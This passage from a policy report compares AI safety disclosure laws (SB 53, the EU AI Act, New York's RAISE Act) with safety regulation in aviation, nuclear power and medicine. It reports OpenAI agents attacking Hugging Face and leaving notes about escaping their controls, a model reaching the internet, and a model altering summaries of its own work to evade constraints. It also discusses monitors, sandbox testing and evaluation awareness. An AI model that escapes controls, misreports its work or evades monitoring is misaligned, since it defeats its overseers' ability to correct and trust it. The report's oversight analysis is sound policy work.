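The Legislature considered a stronger check in an earlier draft of the bill, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the summaries of successive drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol and sent the Attorney General a summary. A California Assembly analysis attributed the delay to the need to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

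Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers this a serious defect. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, describes SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. This avoids a dilemma for legislators, who might choose bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait.

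So far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Cal OES must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a company or test a model. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list questions that California has yet to settle as it implements the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

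Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in its subject. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and another at Cal OES, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says the contributors finished their work on it before they moved.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

European law regulates the quality of the tests more closely. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

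The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. The company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no equivalent statement in any of the three system cards they examined in 2025.

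Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and generally to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months if the models have changed. The commitment to update reports partly addresses the problem of gradual updates. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

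Most of this information goes to the regulator. Signatories need to publish a summary of the model report only where and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public could therefore learn less from a European model report than from a voluntary system card, even though the AI Office learns more.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to companies that give the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

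A requirement to use "state of the art" tests goes out of date less easily than a list of approved tests. If a law had named ExploitBench in the spring of 2026, the test it required would have been nearly saturated by November. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and experts disagree about much of it. The European approach will work only if the AI Office has staff who can tell a weak test from a strong one.

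### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. California allows 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The Act also creates an office to oversee large developers, but it does not prescribe how good their tests must be.

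Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. An audit can make disclosure more reliable, but it improves the tests only if the auditor is allowed to judge whether the tests support the company's conclusions, because a company can follow a framework that relies on weak tests.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank comparing the three state laws, argues that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Recent benchmarks have stayed useful only briefly, which supports this view. However, transparency helps only if someone can detect a bad test from the disclosed information, and a short summary often contains too little for that.

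### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

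OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model.

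Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy organisation, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

Both questions matter under SB 53. The law's good-faith exemption applies to statements, so it could protect OpenAI from a claim that it misled the public about its compliance. It does not expressly apply to the separate offence of failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model, and it might give little weight to a clarification issued with the release. If the court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, it would then have to decide whether indirect tests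 were enough to rule out autonomy, even though SB 53 sets no standard for tests.

The dispute also shows the advantage of making frameworks binding. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

State officials acted more openly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. The coalition, which included Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, alleged that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to his office's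 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Alabama also opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The state is examining whether the company's controls violated consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026), so its case doesn't depend on a special AI statute.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Bonta said developers were legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release, but he did not mention SB 53. The subpoena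 came just after reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice has since subpoenaed OpenAI too, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit company (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

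The definitions in SB 53 may explain why Bonta did not rely on it in public. It limits "critical safety incident" to four kinds of event, three of which require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face attack.

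The remaining kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion might not apply here, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company. An attack by hundreds of agents on another business could therefore fall outside the duty to report, which supports the Carnegie researchers' concern about whether the government will hear about serious incidents.

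These investigations show that officials are willing to use their powers. None of the announcements includes a penalty under SB 53, so it is still unclear what penalty a developer would face in practice for breaking the law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding on California's latest AI bills, executives from six leading technology companies joined President Trump in endorsing a federal approach. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes this approach as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. According to the Associated Press, the accord they signed covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

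The accord's provision for an external auditor goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require one. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a lenient auditor, or dropped the auditor, would face no penalty under it. The accord also doesn't replace state law, because SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and a voluntary agreement isn't federal law.

The two could reinforce each other. A large developer does not have to promise an audit, but if it falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk, California could treat the claim as a false statement about how the company manages that risk and penalize the company.

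## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine document safety

Under SB 53, a developer can publish its safety report and release the model on the same day, because no official has to accept the report first. Aircraft manufacturers, nuclear operators and drug companies also write most of their own safety documents, but must then persuade a regulator that can refuse permission.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

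Before a new American airliner can enter service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety regulations. Early in the process, the manufacturer and the FAA agree which rules apply and what evidence will show compliance with each. The manufacturer then supplies drawings, analyses and the results of laboratory and flight tests. The certificate covers one design, so later changes also need approval.

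Engineers work out how each failure of a system would affect the aircraft, and the worse the effect, the less likely the failure has to be. The FAA's guidance on these assessments, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains how to calculate a failure's average probability per flight hour, which engineers compare with the following limits.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
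|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The regulations also describe these probabilities in words. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", the rarest of the four categories in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, which means that it is not expected to happen during the combined operating lives of all aircraft of that type. A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour is consistent with this definition, since if 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, such a failure would happen 0.3 times on average.

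The target came from accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that and set a goal of less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and divided the goal among them:

*10⁻⁷ per hour / 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each*

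Nobody can observe such a low rate directly, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has two systems that each fail with probability *p* in an hour, and it crashes only if both fail. If a proportion *β* of failures disable both systems at once, then:

*P(both fail) ≈ p² + βp*

If two systems each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing and share no causes of failure, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures affect both systems, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

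Software makes this calculation much harder. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a second copy gives little protection. There is also no known failure rate for a software mistake, as there is for a pump or a valve. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that statistical methods cannot establish that software fails as rarely as life-critical uses require.

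Part of their argument is that testing would take too long. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean trials. By the same reasoning, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict future failures from the rate at which testers find and fix mistakes, but confirming such low rates this way still takes far too much testing. The other way is for separate teams to write different versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will fail independently. Testers could confirm independence only by observing how often the versions fail together, and these joint failures should be about as rare as the failure they are trying to rule out. In a 1986 experiment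 by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini had given a useful rule of thumb in 1993: if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and you know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

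Aviation regulators therefore ask manufacturers for evidence of how they developed their software, not for its failure rate. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every requirement to code and tests, show that the tests exercise the program's decisions thoroughly, and have someone independent check much of the work. AI developers can't supply equivalent evidence for a language model, because training doesn't produce a list of requirements that an engineer could trace to particular weights. System cards therefore rely heavily on tests of the finished model, the kind of evidence that Butler and Finelli found inadequate for very rare failures.

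### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make certification findings on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but they work for the company seeking the certificate.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave wrong readings. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to lower speeds and increased the limit to 2.5 degrees.

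An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function, and that different people had received different pieces of information. The official safety documents were not kept up to date with the design. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to an internal survey of Boeing's authorised employees had perceived undue pressure.

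Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a modification of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which allowed regulators and engineers to concentrate on what had changed. This saves a lot of work, but people may miss an important change. AI developers take a similar risk when they test a model less because they think it resembles an earlier one, or when they rely on results from an earlier snapshot of the model.

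Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for about 20 months, and Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work. The episode is a strong argument against relying on a company's findings without checking them. Certification still had value, because the FAA could demand a redesign and keep the aircraft on the ground until Boeing delivered it. No American official has comparable authority over the release of a language model.

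### Nuclear power and the safety case

A British nuclear operator must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation that its plant is safe enough, and does so with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

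A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. An operator might claim that it can always cool the reactor after losing electrical power. It could argue that two separate systems can each cool the reactor alone and that no single event would disable both. The evidence would include calculations, equipment tests and maintenance records. An inspector can accept all the evidence and still reject the argument, perhaps because both systems draw water from the same tank.

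The operator must also show that it has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable, which means going beyond a minimum standard when a further improvement would be worth its cost. The regulator can refuse permission at important stages, such as starting up a reactor, and can stop work at an operating site. Operators keep the safety case up to date and review it thoroughly about every ten years.

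This power affects designs long before anyone builds them. In 2009, British inspectors objected that the computer systems for running and protecting the EPR, a French reactor, were not independent enough of each other. The designers agreed to add a backup system that doesn't use computers. The designers had to show that the plant would be safe if the original software failed, so the inspectors did not have to prove that it would fail.

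### The Nimrod Review

The British armed forces also use safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The defence company BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before and missed the danger.

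In the 2009 Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". He also criticised the Ministry of Defence team that managed the work and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, which he said had endorsed the safety case without reading BAE's reports. These failures occurred even though the ministry's process formally included an author, an independent reviewer and a customer who could reject the result.

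Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief, when they should have looked for reasons it might be wrong. He recommended shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use.

AI developers could make the same mistake if they start writing a card once everyone expects the release to go ahead. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026. Robinson thinks the companies are not nearly careful enough and wants people to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture. His resignation doesn't prove any particular card wrong, but he saw how OpenAI produced its cards. The Nimrod Review supports his view that requiring a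 document can't make its writers look for bad news.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate them. Stelling and colleagues explain that in AI safety cases, developers usually argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

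*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an argument from inability. The argument's main claim is that a model's hacking abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk. The developer supports it with the more specific claims shown in the table.

| Step | What the developer must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | It has identified the important ways the model could help attackers | Expert analysis of past and possible attacks |
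| Proxy tasks | A model that could give dangerous help could also do the chosen tasks | Expert comparison of the tasks with real attacks |
| Test settings | The tests bring out the model's full ability | Records of tools, prompts, attempts and safeguards |
| Results | The model performs too poorly on the tasks to be dangerous | Scores and transcripts |

A system card often contains evidence for all four steps but leaves the connections between them implicit. The template makes each connection an explicit claim that a reviewer can challenge. It also shows how doubts about individual steps accumulate. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each step, and errors in the steps are independent, the reviewer should be only about 81% confident that all four hold (0.95⁴).

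The template stops working once a model can do the proxy tasks, as Opus 4.6 could with Cybench. The developer then needs harder tasks or an argument that doesn't depend on the model's inability. Anthropic has published hypothetical sketches of such arguments for models capable of sabotage. They rely on examining a model's internals, restricting and monitoring what it does, or showing that its training gave it no incentive to sabotage. Anthropic wrote that nothing in the sketches "constitutes a commitment or a plan".

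Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering, criticise current research on AI safety cases and want it to make better use of methods from established safety-critical industries. A weak inference can go unnoticed in a diagram of claims as easily as in a long report, so developers who adopt the format also need the habit of challenging the argument.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities at each level make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

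The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes specific controls in the proposal. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and would block further progress if a model exceeded set limits on evaluation awareness. They would have AI models attack the sandbox to find gaps, and would keep unalterable records of what agents did. A live monitor would alert a staff member and pause the run if it detected a serious problem.

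A requirement at this stage could prevent harm that a system card comes too late to address, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still unreleased. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the proposal might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

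At the time of the proposal, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that it resumed training on 1 October with extra safeguards. Three days is very little time to write and review a full safety case, although staff may have started earlier.

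By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and then to release. A nuclear regulator also gives permission in stages, but here the company itself decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, supervised by a board committee.

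Outsiders are now starting to examine the arguments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
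- Strong tests and red teaming do not produce such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence can contradict these claims, so testing them is more useful than a general request to check whether a model is safe. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can continue even if Apollo rejects all four claims.

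### Medicine and the trials nobody published

A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on Americans. It submits the plan for each trial, and an ethics board reviews the risks to participants. If the trials go well, the company applies for approval and gives the FDA detailed data, often for individual patients. FDA scientists reanalyse the data, and the agency can inspect trial sites, ask for more evidence or refuse approval.

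The FDA knows about the trials before they produce results, so it can see which ones a company later leaves out of the medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about the same trials.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
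|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials were positive (94%), while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%). Turner and colleagues calculated that the published results made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. The drugs still outperformed placebo in the FDA's data.

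The study could not establish whether companies had decided not to submit the unpublished results, journals had rejected them, or both. A doctor who carefully read every published article would still have reached the wrong conclusion about how well the drugs worked.

Nobody can do the same study for system cards, because no outsider has a complete list of the tests that developers run. A card may accurately describe every test it mentions and still mislead readers if the developer left out several tests that went badly. There is no evidence that developers leave out such tests on anything like the scale that Turner and colleagues found, but without a complete list, there is no way to measure how often they do.

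In response, leading medical journals refused from 2005 to publish a trial unless its organisers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. American law has required registration and the publication of results for many trials since 2007. As in pre-registered uplift trials, researchers must name their main outcome in advance, but they can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

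Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Trial registration is a plausible reason for the drop, though better standard treatment may also have made further gains harder. A 2022 follow-up study by Turner and colleagues found less exaggeration of the benefits of newer antidepressants than of older ones, but it had too few trials to rule out chance.

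Disclosure rules also need enforcement. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported that organisers had published results on time for only 41% of the trials covered by the American law, and that the government had not fined anyone. California, which has no record yet of penalties under SB 53, could have the same problem.

Journals also ask researchers to complete a reporting checklist called CONSORT, which covers details such as how they assigned patients to groups and how many dropped out. STREAM serves a similar purpose for chemical and biological benchmarks. Journal editors can enforce CONSORT by rejecting a paper that leaves something out, but nobody can reject an incomplete system card.

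### After approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, or one that appears only after long use. Companies therefore must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Millions of people had taken the painkiller Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval. A new trial had found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and related events among people taking the drug as among those on a placebo.

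In aviation, manufacturers must similarly report certain failures to the FAA, which can order airlines to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, so the officials who approved a design don't also decide whether they made a mistake.

AI developers have begun to report incidents outside system cards. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a new OpenAI framework under which any employee can flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to disclose it, though technical staff make the decision. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and often late, because it had waited until it had several cases or until the next system card. In one of the new cases, an unreleased model changed summaries of its own work so that it could disregard its usual constraints. OpenAI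 found 27 instances of this.

OpenAI warns that these cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. Reports of side effects have the same weakness, because nobody knows how many go unreported. But the FDA can combine reports from different companies and order further studies, while OpenAI investigates itself and chooses what to publish. American agencies have issued ten practices for handling AI incidents in training and testing, including notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

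### Auditors and the firms that pay them

A publicly traded company has to hire an independent accounting firm to audit its accounts. The auditor can refuse to endorse the accounts, but the company can hire a different auditor the next year. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

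Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and making independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, but two decades of supervision have not solved the problem.

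Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, who normally worked for the factories they inspected. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

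Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned their own standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. The companies know the technology better than any government, but a body they control would have little reason to adopt a standard its founders might fail.

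Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access, which gives developers some of the influence a paying client has. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

### The same questions for a system card

The table compares the arrangements for system cards with those for aircraft and medicines in the United States and for nuclear power in Britain.

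| | Author | Who must accept it | Main evidence | After acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Manufacturer | FAA, which delegates some findings to the manufacturer's staff | Analyses, tests and records of development | Mandatory failure reports, ordered repairs and approval of changes |
| Nuclear plant | Operator | Office for Nuclear Regulation | A structured argument with supporting analysis and tests | Inspections, ten-year reviews and power to stop operations |
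| Medicine | Drug company | FDA | Trials planned in advance, with patient data | Reports of side effects, further studies and possible withdrawal |
| AI model | Developer | The developer's own leaders | Tests that the developer mostly chooses, with some outside evaluation | Corrections, monitoring and reports of a narrow class of incidents |

The biggest difference is that AI developers can release a model without a regulator first accepting their safety document, even in Europe, where the Commission can withdraw a model from the market.

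### How far the comparison holds

AI developers can reasonably object that these industries have much more accident data. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target came from decades of accident records, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, while some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. Developers need a way to prevent those accidents that doesn't depend on learning from earlier ones.

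Nuclear engineers began estimating the probability of severe accidents when they had seen very few, so the lack of an accident record does not by itself rule out such estimates. In 1975 a major American study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The researchers had data on how often pumps, valves and operators failed, and they combined these rates using diagrams of how an accident could develop. Critics found that the study had understated its uncertainty, but they could examine the calculation part by part.

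AI researchers can't yet do this, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates and researchers don't agree on all the ways it might fail. Some of the dangers also come from people who look for weaknesses. Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

AI designs also change faster. An airliner may stay in production for decades with changes that regulators approve one by one, while an AI developer may release new models weeks apart. At that pace, even a review of several months might cover a model that the company had already replaced. Regulators could require developers to slow down, but that would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. The FDA faced criticism for delaying useful drugs during the AIDS crisis, and it introduced faster routes to approval for treatments of serious illnesses.

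Numerical failure targets therefore don't transfer to AI. A developer that claimed a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would be inventing the figure, because it lacks the accident record and component data to justify it. A lengthy approval process for a fixed design also transfers poorly, unless developers release models much less often. Safety cases can transfer, but for now they would mainly show how strong or weak the argument for safety is, and a regulator shouldn't treat a completed one as proof of low risk.

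Developers could register tests in advance without any of the missing knowledge. Before testing a model, a developer could give an outside body a list of its planned tests, the number of attempts and the results that would change its decision. It could keep dangerous details confidential and add tests later if it labelled them as additions. In the final card, it would have to account for every test on the list, including any it cancelled. This would have addressed thezvi's complaint about the missing cut-off in the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise, because the developer would have had to set one before anyone saw the scores.

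Mandatory incident reports and independent investigations also transfer to AI, as do rules that make an approval lapse when the product changes. Reports and investigations are more urgent in a field without a long accident record, because they start that record. Confidentiality is not a major obstacle to any of these practices, given the precautions that Charnock and colleagues describe.

The power to refuse approval is harder to transfer to AI, mostly because there are too few competent regulators. A nuclear inspector can reject an operator's argument because the inspectorate employs people who understand reactors and the law requires the operator to convince them. An AI regulator without enough specialists might approve whatever developers submitted, as happened with parts of the 737 MAX, or refuse models for poor reasons. The regulator could start with a narrower power to stop a release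 when a developer hasn't run the tests it registered or can't explain a result that crossed the developer's own threshold. Officials could make those decisions without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.
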